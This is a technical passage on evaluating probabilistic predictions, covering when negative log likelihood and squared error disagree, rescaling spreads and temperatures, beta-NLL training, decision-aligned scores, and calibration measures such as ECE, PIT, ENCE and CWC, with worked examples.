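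One could object that nobody would fix the noise at such a value. In the second case, therefore, Deshpande and colleagues fitted every free parameter by maximum likelihood, on 100,000 training points. The inputs ran from 0 to 25, and each outcome equalled its input plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The noise variance was 1. They compared two linear models, each wrong in a different respect:

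| Model | Mean | Noise | Test log likelihood | Root mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | $\theta x$ (correct form) | Gaussian (wrong shape) | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Laplace | $0.45+\theta x$ (wrong intercept) | Laplace (correct shape) | −1.389 | 1.025 |

The disagreement is not due to chance. The test set had 395,000 cases, the standard error of each log likelihood was 0.002, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two errors did not overlap.

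The rankings differ because of the shape of the noise. The true distribution would have a log likelihood of about −1.347. The Gaussian model falls short by about 0.07 because of its shape, and the Laplace model by about 0.04 because of its intercept, which its fitted slope partly offsets. The difference in error is tiny in practical terms, since the outcomes have a variance of about 53 and both models have an NMSE of about 0.02. The sine-wave case is the more serious warning, because the model that had the higher likelihood missed the signal altogether.

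### A better likelihood without better uncertainty

Conversely, a better NLL does not prove that the uncertainty estimates are better. NLL also depends on accuracy, so it can improve while the uncertainty estimates get worse, as Sluijterman and colleagues point out. For example, if the accurate model in the previous section predicted a spread of 0.12, well below its actual error of 0.2, it would still have a better NLL than the less accurate but well-calibrated model.

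Their practical example is the 2016 paper in which Gal and Ghahramani introduced Monte Carlo dropout. The paper compared dropout with two earlier ways of obtaining uncertainty from neural networks, using a popular benchmark of ten regression datasets. Dropout had a better or comparable log likelihood on all ten datasets, but it also had a lower root mean squared error on nine of them. Sluijterman and colleagues conclude that one cannot immediately tell whether the better likelihood came from the predicted mean or the predicted spread.

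When a table reports both root mean squared error and NLL, readers can roughly estimate how much accuracy alone would improve NLL by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two models' errors. For example, a 10% smaller error would improve NLL by 0.105. This estimate is exact only when each model's predicted spread is constant, so rescoring the models is better when their predictions are available.

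### Refitting the spread on validation data

To separate the two influences, one can multiply every stated standard deviation by a single factor $s$, chosen on validation data that played no part in training. For Gaussian predictions with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the factor with the lowest NLL on $n$ validation cases satisfies

$$s^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

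An $s$ of 1 means the spread had the right overall size, and an $s$ of 3 means it should have been three times as large. The next step is to score the rescaled model on the test set. Rescaling leaves the means unchanged, so any change in NLL comes from the scale.

It helps to compute a further score, with the same means but one constant spread for all cases, equal to the root mean squared error on the validation data. This score reflects accuracy alone. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on half of the cases and 0.5 on the other half, and the model knows which half is which but states a third of the correct spread everywhere:

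| Version of the model | NLL |
| --- | --- |
| Spread as stated | 2.82 |
| Spread multiplied by 3 | −0.08 |
| One constant spread | 0.40 |

The wrong scale raises the NLL by 2.90. Knowing which cases are noisy lowers it by 0.48, the gap between the last two rows. The original NLL alone would have made the model look hopeless, although a single scaling factor corrects its only fault.

In the sine-wave example, refitting the scale would bring the periodic model's NLL to about 0.38 and leave the smooth model's at about 1.11, so NLL would rank the models in the same order as the errors do. Refitting would not change the linear example, because both spreads are already the best size and the models differ in shape. Giving both models a Gaussian shape before scoring them results in NLLs of 1.42 and 1.44, again in the same order as the errors.

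Some benchmarks already include refitting. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train networks that output both a mean and a variance, and fitted one scaling factor per network on held-out data. Without this scaling, the NLLs were extremely poor. A large network can fit every training point almost exactly, including the noise, so its training errors shrink towards zero and its predicted variances shrink with them. The predicted variances still often ranked cases correctly by uncertainty, and the scaling factor corrected their overall size.

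They also proposed a method that shows where an improvement comes from. They took networks trained with a constant spread, froze them, and fitted only a new variance estimate on the held-out data. For one of the energies of small molecules, the original and modified networks had the same mean absolute error, 5.64, because they predicted the same means. The NLL improved from −2.85 to −3.46, and all of that gain must come from better uncertainty estimates.

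The validation set doesn't need to be large. With roughly Gaussian errors, estimating $s$ from $n$ cases adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected NLL, or 0.0025 for 200 cases. But the rescaled score describes the model only after its spreads are rescaled, so users who will receive the original spreads need the original score too.

For classifiers, the counterpart of $s$ is a temperature. A classifier usually computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which class ranks first. Sluijterman and colleagues credit Ashukha and colleagues (2020) with identifying the mixture of accuracy and uncertainty in classification. The remedy Ashukha and colleagues propose, the calibrated log likelihood, compares classifiers only after adjusting each with its best temperature, fitted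 on separate cases. For the earlier classifier that always gave a probability of 0.99 and was right 80% of the time, that temperature would be about 3.3. Its probability would drop to 0.80 and its NLL would drop from 0.93 to 0.50, the same as for the classifier that gave 0.80 from the start.

### How training on NLL can leave the mean badly fitted

NLL is also the usual training loss for networks that output a mean and a variance, and training on it can make the predicted mean less accurate. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using a sine wave of height 0.4 with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). A network trained on squared error learned the wave within 100,000 updates. A network trained on NLL still fit it poorly after 10 million, and changing the optimiser,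 settings and architecture did not fix the problem.

The explanation lies in the gradient, which determines how far each training case moves the network's outputs. For one case, the gradients of the Gaussian NLL are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

The pull on the mean is the error divided by the stated variance, so a large variance suppresses it. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same effect for regression on unevenly distributed targets and calls it "optimization laziness". Training then goes wrong as follows:

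1. The network first learns roughly the best straight line and raises its variance to match the remaining errors. Errors above and below the line cancel, so little pushes the mean to bend.
2. By chance, or because the data are not quite symmetric, the network begins to fit one part of the wave.
3. The variance shrinks in that part to match the smaller errors, which strengthens the pull of the cases there.
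4. The other cases have less and less influence by comparison. The network has in effect labelled them as noise, although a better mean would predict them almost exactly.

Seitzer and colleagues call the result undersampling because it affects the mean in the same way as training on squared error while rarely sampling the difficult cases. In the sine-wave experiment, the effective chance of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

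The true mean and variance still have the lowest expected NLL, so the problem lies in how the network is trained, not in the score. The weighting helps when the noise is real. If two measurements of one quantity have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, their plain average has a variance of about 0.25, while weighting them by the inverse of their variances reduces it to about 0.01. But early in training, the network cannot distinguish noise from a pattern it has yet to learn.

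Their remedy, $\beta$-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a fixed number, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing it. The pull on the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

Suppose the stated spread matches the errors, which are 0.01 in a well-fitted region and 0.3 in a badly fitted one. The pull of a single case is then:

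| Training loss | Case with error 0.01 | Case with error 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLL ($\beta=0$) | 100 | 3.3 |
| $\beta$-NLL with $\beta=0.5$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\beta$-NLL with $\beta=1$, or squared error | 0.01 | 0.3 |

With $\beta$-NLL, the gradient for the variance in a single case is still zero when the variance equals the squared error, so the network still learns a sensible spread. However, Seitzer and colleagues warn against using the value of $\beta$-NLL to evaluate a model. With $\beta=1$ and the constant left out, the value for one case is half of $(y-\mu)^2+\sigma^2\ln\sigma^2$. Always predicting a variance of 0.37 minimises the second term, however large the errors. Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring training with the ordinary NLL and, if the mean matters, the root mean squared error.

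They tested $\beta$-NLL on twelve standard regression datasets. On root mean squared error, training on NLL was statistically indistinguishable from the best method on five datasets, $\beta=0.5$ on seven, and training on squared error on all twelve. So $\beta$-NLL recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On the dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, $\beta=0.5$ reduced the error from 2.25 to 1.12 and raised the log likelihood from −3.22 to −2.41. By the rough check above, the smaller error alone would account for 0.70 of the 0.81 gain in log likelihood.

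The two scores also disagree in some of their other experiments. In a task with small pictures of clothing, $\beta=0.5$ lowered the error from 0.170 to 0.125 but also lowered the log likelihood from 1,940 to 1,639. With handwritten digits, a loss based on the heavier-tailed Student t distribution had a log likelihood of 4,291, against 2,220 for $\beta=0.5$, but an error of 0.273 against 0.151. Choosing by likelihood alone would have favored the Student t loss despite its much larger error.

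### Newer evidence on the training problem

Later papers have adopted the remedy, though this is weak evidence that it works. *Patch2Loc* (2025), a method for detecting brain lesions, uses $\beta=0.5$ to avoid poor solutions, and *Halo* (2026) trains forecasting models with $\beta$-NLL, aiming to make point forecasts more accurate by modelling the variance.

Direct comparisons are mixed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, predicted how evenly chemicals are distributed among particles in the air, and compared training losses under ten strategies for choosing which cases to label. The lowest root mean squared error reached with $\beta=0.5$ was lower than with ordinary NLL under five strategies, higher under four and equal under one. With $\beta=1$ it was higher than with NLL under eight of the ten. The lowest error overall, 0.0642, came from combining their own loss and strategy.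 That loss trains the mean on squared error and lets the variance influence only the features that the two outputs share.

Jordahn and colleagues did not find the training problem. In their experiments on molecules, faces, house prices and songs, all of the methods had similar mean absolute errors, and on house prices ordinary NLL did slightly better (0.291) than training with a constant spread (0.308). They ended training once the mean stopped improving on held-out data. Many researchers instead stop when the validation NLL is lowest, and Jordahn and colleagues suspect that this causes some of the poor means. This is plausible because, as a large network starts to fit the noise in its training data, its variances become too small and its validation NLL can rise even while its mean is still improving. But early stopping cannot explain why a network failed to learn the sine wave in 10 million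 updates. The training problem is real, but it is still unclear how often it affects large networks on ordinary data.

A better-behaved loss also does not fix overconfidence. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) studies networks that infer the hidden settings of a simulator from its output. On its test problem, $\beta$-NLL with $\beta=1$ raised the log likelihood by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the gap to the paper's own method, and left the error of the mean almost unchanged. The network remained overconfident because it learned its variance from errors on the same cases that had trained its mean, which are smaller than its errors on new cases.

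That suggests training the mean first and fitting the variance afterwards on held-out data, as Jordahn and colleagues did. But a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information needed to predict the variance. If one input determines the mean and another determines the noise, the last layer may retain no information about the second input. They therefore also fitted the variance using the network's intermediate layers, which usually gave a better NLL than using the last layer alone.

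### What the scores imply about the cost of abstaining

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that when error and log likelihood disagree, which one a user should follow depends on the decisions the model will support. They also argue that each score has a built-in assumption about those decisions. They call a score decision-aligned with a family of decisions if it ranks models exactly as the average loss from those decisions would, for some weighting of the possible stakes.

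Their main example in regression is a user who can decline to use a prediction. For each case the user either accepts the predicted mean and pays the squared error, or abstains and pays a fixed cost $\lambda$, perhaps the fee of a human expert. The sensible rule is to accept the prediction when the stated variance is at most $\lambda$. If the evaluator does not know $\lambda$, they can average the user's cost over many values of it. Give each $\lambda$ above some small limit $\varepsilon$ the weight $\varepsilon/\lambda^2$, and assume that all stated variances exceed $\varepsilon$. The average cost of one case is then

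$$\int_{\varepsilon}^{\sigma^2}\lambda\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda^2}\,d\lambda+(y-\mu)^2\int_{\sigma^2}^{\infty}\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda^2}\,d\lambda=\varepsilon\left[\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Apart from constants, this is the Gaussian NLL. Ranking models by NLL therefore amounts to assuming that the penalty for abstaining is usually very small, since half of the weight falls on penalties between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. Ranking them by squared error amounts to assuming an infinite penalty, so the user accepts every prediction. Schneider and colleagues call both assumptions pathological.

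Which of the two Gaussian processes fitted to the sine wave is better depends on the penalty $\lambda$ for abstaining. The periodic model had a mean squared error of 0.13 and a stated variance of at least 1.6, while both figures were about 0.54 for the smooth model. If the penalty is below 0.54, the user abstains under either model and incurs the same loss. Between 0.54 and 1.6, the user accepts only the smooth model's predictions, which gives a lower loss than abstaining. Above 1.6, the user accepts both models' predictions, and the periodic model's loss is much lower. With weights of $1/\lambda^2$, the smooth model's advantage in the middle range comes to 0.42 and the periodic model's advantage above it to 0.26, which is why the smooth model has the better NLL. The periodic model is the better choice for someone who has to act on every prediction, because its squared error is lower.

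As an alternative, Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weighting openly and using the resulting average cost as the score. For abstention, they put most of the weight on fairly low costs, with a peak at 10% of the target's variance. They tested ten classification and ten regression models on five datasets each and measured how well each score's ranking agreed with the ranking by realised cost, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Their scores agreed best on the decisions they were designed for. This result is nearly guaranteed by construction, so it is weak evidence about other decisions.

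A more demanding test used the payoffs of a wind farm operator who sells electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if the forecast is wrong. The median $\tau$ was −0.16 for NLL, 0.09 for squared error and 0.16 for both new scores. All four ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero. This is evidence against using NLL to guide this decision, but the new scores did only slightly better. Schneider and colleagues report more reliable agreement in two further case studies, on credit approval and peer-to-peer lending.

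Defenders of NLL can reply that a general-purpose score cannot reflect how much each error matters to a particular user. Any replacement weighting is also a guess, and a benchmark's designer could choose one that favours a particular model. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend publishing the weighting, trying several, and reporting the results alongside the standard scores. Expected NLL is lowest for the true distribution, which is the best basis for every decision. But all real models are imperfect, and the choice between two of them can depend on which errors matter most. Deshpande and colleagues similarly argue that calling log likelihood a "non-informative" choice of loss does not make it a substitute for every other loss. When evaluators know how much each error matters, they should calculate the resulting loss on the test data. Otherwise, NLL is a reasonable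 default, provided that an error score accompanies it.

### Reading NMSE and NLL together

In the grid below, a good NMSE is far below 1, and a good NLL is far below that of the trivial Gaussian baseline.

A model with a good NMSE but a bad NLL is usually overconfident. At an NMSE of 0.04, a constant spread would have to exceed 1.6, which is more than the target's standard deviation, to be wide enough to make the NLL worse than the trivial model's.

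A model can have a bad NMSE and a good NLL if the size of its errors varies between cases and it predicts that variation well. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on 90% of cases and 3 on the remaining 10%, and the model predicts these standard deviations correctly. The NMSE is 0.91, but the NLL is −0.54, which is 1.96 better than the trivial model's. Such a model is very useful to someone who can set the noisy cases aside. If a model with the same NMSE predicted a constant spread, its NLL could be at most 0.05 better than the trivial model's.

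| | Good NLL | Bad NLL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Good NMSE** | The means are accurate and the spread is not badly wrong. Refit the scale to see whether accuracy is hiding a moderate error in the spread. | The means are accurate but the model is probably overconfident, or a few outliers fall far into thin tails. Refit the scale, then try a heavier-tailed distribution. |
| **Bad NMSE** | The model may know which cases it can predict, so look at the error on its most confident cases. Also check for repeated target values that narrow spikes could exploit. | The means carry little information and the spread does not admit it. Check for a training failure, a mistake in the units, or test data unlike the training data. |

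## What calibration adds and what it cannot show

Calibration is narrower than negative log likelihood: it is only about whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be its stated probability. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

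$$E[Y\mid Z]=Z.$$

With more than two classes, researchers usually check calibration only for the class that the model ranks first. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) uses a stricter definition, under which every class must occur as often as predicted among all cases given the same set of probabilities. A classifier that always assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to classes that occur 60%, 10% and 30% of the time passes the usual check but fails the stricter one.

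Suppose a forecaster issued only four different probabilities of rain over 200 days:

| Stated probability | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. These four points form a flatter line that crosses the diagonal because the forecaster was overconfident about both rain and dry weather.

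The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is (100 × 0.15 + 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.15) / 200, or about 0.14. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident forecaster could have the same ECE.

### How the choice of bins affects the result

Most classifiers output a different probability for almost every case, so analysts group similar probabilities into bins. Within each bin, they compare the average predicted probability with how often the outcome occurred.

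Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If all 200 days went into one bin, the average stated probability would be 0.38 and the frequency of rain 0.42. The ECE would drop from 0.14 to 0.04 with no change in the forecasts.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they hold so few cases that chance alone produces gaps. In a bin of $k$ cases with a true frequency $p$, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an average gap of about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For 1,000 cases with probabilities near 0.8, this gives an ECE of about 0.03 with ten equal bins and 0.10 with a hundred. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns that the ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error and depends strongly on the number of bins.

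If bins have equal width, some may be almost empty. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this, but their edges can nearly coincide when a classifier's outputs cluster near 0 and 1. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) mentions this difficulty.

The choice of binning rule does not always change the calibration error much. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applied five binning rules to one model's confidences and got errors between 0.133 and 0.156. The ranking was the same under all five rules, with the original confidences worse than both corrected versions. Comparisons under a shared binning rule can therefore be sound even when the absolute value means little.

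### Calibration of numerical predictions

For regression, the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A Gaussian 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean. In the opening example, one of the four outcomes fell inside model A's 95% interval and all four fell inside model B's.

Coverage tests one level at a time. The probability integral transform (PIT) tests them all by computing, for each outcome, the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred:

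$$u_i=F_i(y_i).$$

If the predictive distributions are correct and continuous, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram with peaks at both ends means that outcomes land in the tails too often, so the stated spread is too small. For example, if a model states half the true standard deviation of Gaussian errors, 41% of the PIT values lie below 0.05 or above 0.95 instead of 10%, so its 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes. A hump in the middle indicates too large a spread, and a slope indicates that the predictions are systematically too high or too low. The software package *recalibratiNN*, available on R-universe, uses PIT values to diagnose and correct miscalibration.

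A third check compares the stated variance with the squared error. Their averages can agree even if the model overstates its uncertainty on some cases and understates it on others. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) reduces this problem by sorting the cases into bins by stated standard deviation. If $v_j$ is the average stated variance in bin $j$ and $r_j$ the root mean squared error there, then over $J$ bins

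$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|\sqrt{v_j}-r_j|}{\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

ENCE penalizes a spread that is too small more than one that is too large by the same factor. A spread of a third of the true error gives an ENCE of 2, while a spread of three times the true error gives 0.67.

Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, found that the ENCE of a calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins. In his simulation with 5,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model had an ENCE of about 5% with 36 bins. He suggests computing the ENCE for several numbers of bins, fitting a straight line against the square root of the number of bins, and taking the line's value at zero. For a set of 13,885 predicted molecular energies, this reduced the ENCE from about 5% to about 2%.

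### Sharpness and the ability to rank errors

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases. On the 200 days above, a forecaster who always stated 0.42, the overall frequency of rain, would have had an ECE of 0, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The counterpart in regression is the trivial Gaussian model that always predicts the training mean.

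Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. For the models in the earlier examples, whose target has a variance of 1, the 95% interval is 3.92 wide for the mean predictor and 0.78 wide for the accurate honest model. If the errors are Gaussian, both intervals cover 95% of outcomes, so the narrower one is more useful. Sharpness alone doesn't show that a model's predictions are good. The overconfident model's 95% interval is only 0.20 wide, but it covers only 38% of outcomes.

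Ranking likely errors is a separate ability, commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for misclassification. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the rain forecaster answers "rain" when the probability exceeds 0.5 and "dry" otherwise. Of the 150 answers with a confidence of 0.95, 120 were right, and of the 50 with a confidence of 0.70, 30 were right. The AUROC is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the constant forecast. If the forecaster had stated confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 instead, calibration would have been perfect, but the AUROC would still have been 0.60 because the order of the answers would not have changed.

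### Splitting a score into its parts

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score combine calibration with the ability to separate cases, and Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into these parts. Let $f=E[Y\mid Z]$ be the true frequency of the event when the forecaster states $Z$. Given $Z$, the difference $Y-f$ averages zero, so the cross term vanishes when one expands the square:

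$$E[(Z-Y)^2]=E[(Z-f)^2]+E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid Z)].$$

The average variance that remains after the forecast is the total variance less the variance that the forecast accounts for. Hence

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{E[(Z-f)^2]}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Resolution is higher when the event's frequency differs more between forecasts. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The word "sharpness" is also confusing, because *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses it for the remaining variance $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid Z)]$, which depends on the outcomes.

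Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score for a finite set of classes splits in the same way. For NLL, the uncertainty is the entropy of the overall frequencies. Resolution is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the frequencies observed after each forecast to the overall ones, and reliability is the average divergence from those observed frequencies to the stated probabilities. The rain forecaster's scores are:

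| Part | Brier score | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Resolution (subtract) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Reliability (add) | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The constant forecast of 0.42 has no resolution and no miscalibration, so its Brier score is 0.24 and its NLL is 0.68. The overconfident forecaster beats it on both scores despite a much worse ECE. A useful forecast needs more resolution than reliability error (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013). The overconfident forecaster's miscalibration cancels 30% of the benefit of its resolution under the Brier score but 81% under NLL (calculated before rounding), because NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

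Forecasts can have high resolution and still be wrong. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a forecaster who states a probability of rain of 0 before every rainy day and 1 before every dry day has the highest possible resolution. Reversing these forecasts would make every one of them right, but as stated, their reliability term is 1 and their Brier score is the worst possible.

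The estimated parts also depend on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes the CORP method, which corrects the forecasts by merging neighbouring values until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Miscalibration is how much this correction improves the score, and discrimination (the counterpart of resolution) is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast. Neither can be negative. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) discusses how to extend such decompositions to scores for continuous outcomes.

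### Recalibration by temperature or variance scaling

Bröcker also showed that replacing each stated probability $Z$ with the true frequency $f$ gives the best expected score possible from the forecasts alone. Recalibration methods approximate this replacement after training, using held-out data. Temperature scaling, which the previous section used to compare classifiers, divides all class scores by one constant $T$.

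Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger introduced temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), after finding that calibration had worsened as neural networks became more accurate. They judged it the simplest and fastest of the methods they tried, and often the most effective. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), deep classifiers are commonly overconfident, so the best temperature is usually above 1.

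In the rain example, a temperature of 2.12 changes 0.95 to 0.80, 0.70 to 0.60, 0.30 to 0.40 and 0.05 to 0.20. These probabilities almost match the observed frequencies in the calibration table, so the ECE drops to almost zero, the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18 and the NLL from 0.65 to 0.54. The accuracy stays at 75% and the AUROC at 0.60, and the resolution doesn't change. Recalibration cannot add information about which days are hard to predict.

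With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, though not which class ranks first in each case. Suppose there are 57 classes and two pictures. In the first picture, the top class has one close rival, 0.5 behind in score, and the others are far behind. In the second, all 56 rivals are 4.6 behind. The top probabilities are 0.62 and 0.64 before scaling, but 0.56 and 0.15 at a temperature of 2, so the order reverses. Such extreme cases are rare, so the AUROC usually changes little.

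For regression, variance scaling means refitting the spread, as described in the previous section. It doesn't change the NMSE or the ranking of cases by uncertainty. More flexible methods can correct different parts of the range by different amounts, but they need more data and can do worse. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing correction, reduced the ECE from 0.143 to 0.108, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.073. Neither scaling nor the more flexible methods are reliable far from the data used to fit them.

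### How averages hide faults

A model's prediction intervals can have correct coverage overall but not for each kind of case. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the true function almost exactly but assumes constant noise when the noise varies with the input. Its 68% intervals covered 65% of outcomes, close enough to pass most checks, but they were too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

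For example, suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on half of the cases and 0.5 on the other half. An interval of ±0.64 for every case covers almost all outcomes in the first half and 80% in the second, which averages to 90%. Someone who uses the interval only for cases in the second half will see 20% of outcomes fall outside it, twice the 10% they would expect from the average.

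Other checks can miss the same fault. If the model gives every case the same predictive distribution, whose shape around the mean matches the overall mixture of quiet and noisy errors, then coverage is right at every level and the PIT histogram is flat. Variance scaling changes nothing, because the average variance is already right. The ENCE also misses the fault, because the stated standard deviations are all equal and cannot be used to separate the cases. Finding the fault requires sorting the cases by an input that predicts the noise. Pernot therefore distinguishes consistency, which is calibration at each level of stated uncertainty, from adaptivity, which is calibration across the inputs.

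In medicine, such hidden faults could affect the very patients a model is meant to identify. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested classifiers of clinical conditions and found much larger calibration errors for patients who had a condition than for those who did not, a difference that the overall ECE did not show. This held whatever the number of bins. QUMPHY, a European metrology project, applied eight uncertainty methods to detecting an irregular heartbeat and estimating blood pressure. Local checks revealed behaviour that the usual global measures missed, and the best method depended on the measure used.

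Sluijterman and colleagues use "pointwise coverage" for coverage that is correct at every input and "marginal coverage" for coverage that is correct on average. A weather forecaster could achieve 90% marginal coverage by predicting a single wrong temperature on three days of a 30-day month and a range from −100 to 100 degrees on the other days.

A single test set cannot establish even marginal coverage, because the intervals depend on the training data. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, $f(x)=ax$, with unknown slope $a$, and the data give a 95% confidence interval for the slope from 0.9 to 1.1. The interval for the line at any positive $x$ then runs from $0.9x$ to $1.1x$. If the true slope is 1.05, the interval contains the true line at every input. If the slope is 1.15, the interval contains the line only at zero, where all such lines meet. A valid procedure therefore covers all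 nonzero inputs for 95% of training sets and none of them for the other 5%. Coverage of 0% or 100% on one dataset does not show whether the procedure is valid.

The coverage of prediction intervals varies less, but still considerably. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a line to 25 points, built a theoretically exact 80% prediction interval and measured its coverage on 500 test points. Over 500 repetitions, the coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. Having only 500 test points would by itself produce a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, so most of the variation came from the training data.

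To fix this, they simulate about 100 training sets, refit the model to each, and record the coverage separately at every test input. They then average the squared differences from the intended level. They compared two methods at the 90% level in a simulation where the noise grew away from the centre. A bootstrap, which trains networks on resampled data, assumed constant noise. Concrete dropout, a variant of Monte Carlo dropout, learned the noise from the inputs. The bootstrap had slightly better average coverage, but its mean squared difference was 0.011, against 0.0011 for dropout. At a given input, the bootstrap's coverage was typically off by about 10 percentage points and dropout's by about 3. This test needs a known source of data, or a dataset large enough to split into many training sets, so most applied studies cannot use it directly.

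### When calibration measures conflict

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, using deep ensembles of five networks. On the real data, the measures fell into two main groups. One contained proper scores such as NLL and CRPS, along with root mean squared error and sharpness, and the other contained measures based on thresholds or bins. The two groups ranked the models in partly reversed order. The team then applied four recalibration methods to the real datasets. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one measure improved by more than 3% while another worsened by more than 3%. A researcher could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing the measure afterwards.

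To find out which measures to trust, they generated perfectly calibrated predictions, then distorted the means, the spreads or both. They recommend the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which detected these distortions most reliably. They also advise using at least 500 to 1,000 test cases.

But they define calibration broadly, as accurate predictions together with correct uncertainty estimates. Under the narrower definition used here, some of the conflict is expected, because the 13 measures include root mean squared error and sharpness, which do not measure calibration. The broad definition also affects the recommendation, because two of the four kinds of damage altered the means, which favours measures that respond to accuracy. Yet the ENCE does not measure accuracy in general, because a model that always predicts the mean with the right spread has an ENCE of 0.

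The 3% threshold also puts NLL at a disadvantage to the ENCE. If a model's predicted standard deviation is 90% of the correct value, its expected NLL rises by only 0.012, and whether that is a 3% change depends on the target's units. The ENCE is near 0 for a calibrated model, so the same error changes it by a large percentage.

The CWC has a more serious weakness. If $W$ is the average interval width divided by the target's range, $C$ the observed coverage and $\lambda$ the intended coverage, then

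$$\mathrm{CWC}=W\left(1+\mathbf 1\{C<\lambda\}\,e^{\eta(\lambda-C)}\right),$$

where the user chooses $\eta$, usually 50. At an intended coverage of 95%, an observed 95% leaves the width as it is, 94.9% roughly doubles it and 90% multiplies it by 13. With 1,000 test cases, exactly correct intervals fall below 95% nearly half the time by chance, and their score then at least doubles.

The CWC is also not proper. In *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, Pinson and Tastu (2014) constructed an outcome between 0 and 1 for which the best central 90% interval has a width of 0.966. A forecaster who states the whole range 90% of the time, and the single value 0.5 otherwise, also achieves 90% coverage. These useless intervals have an average width of only 0.9, so they get the better CWC.

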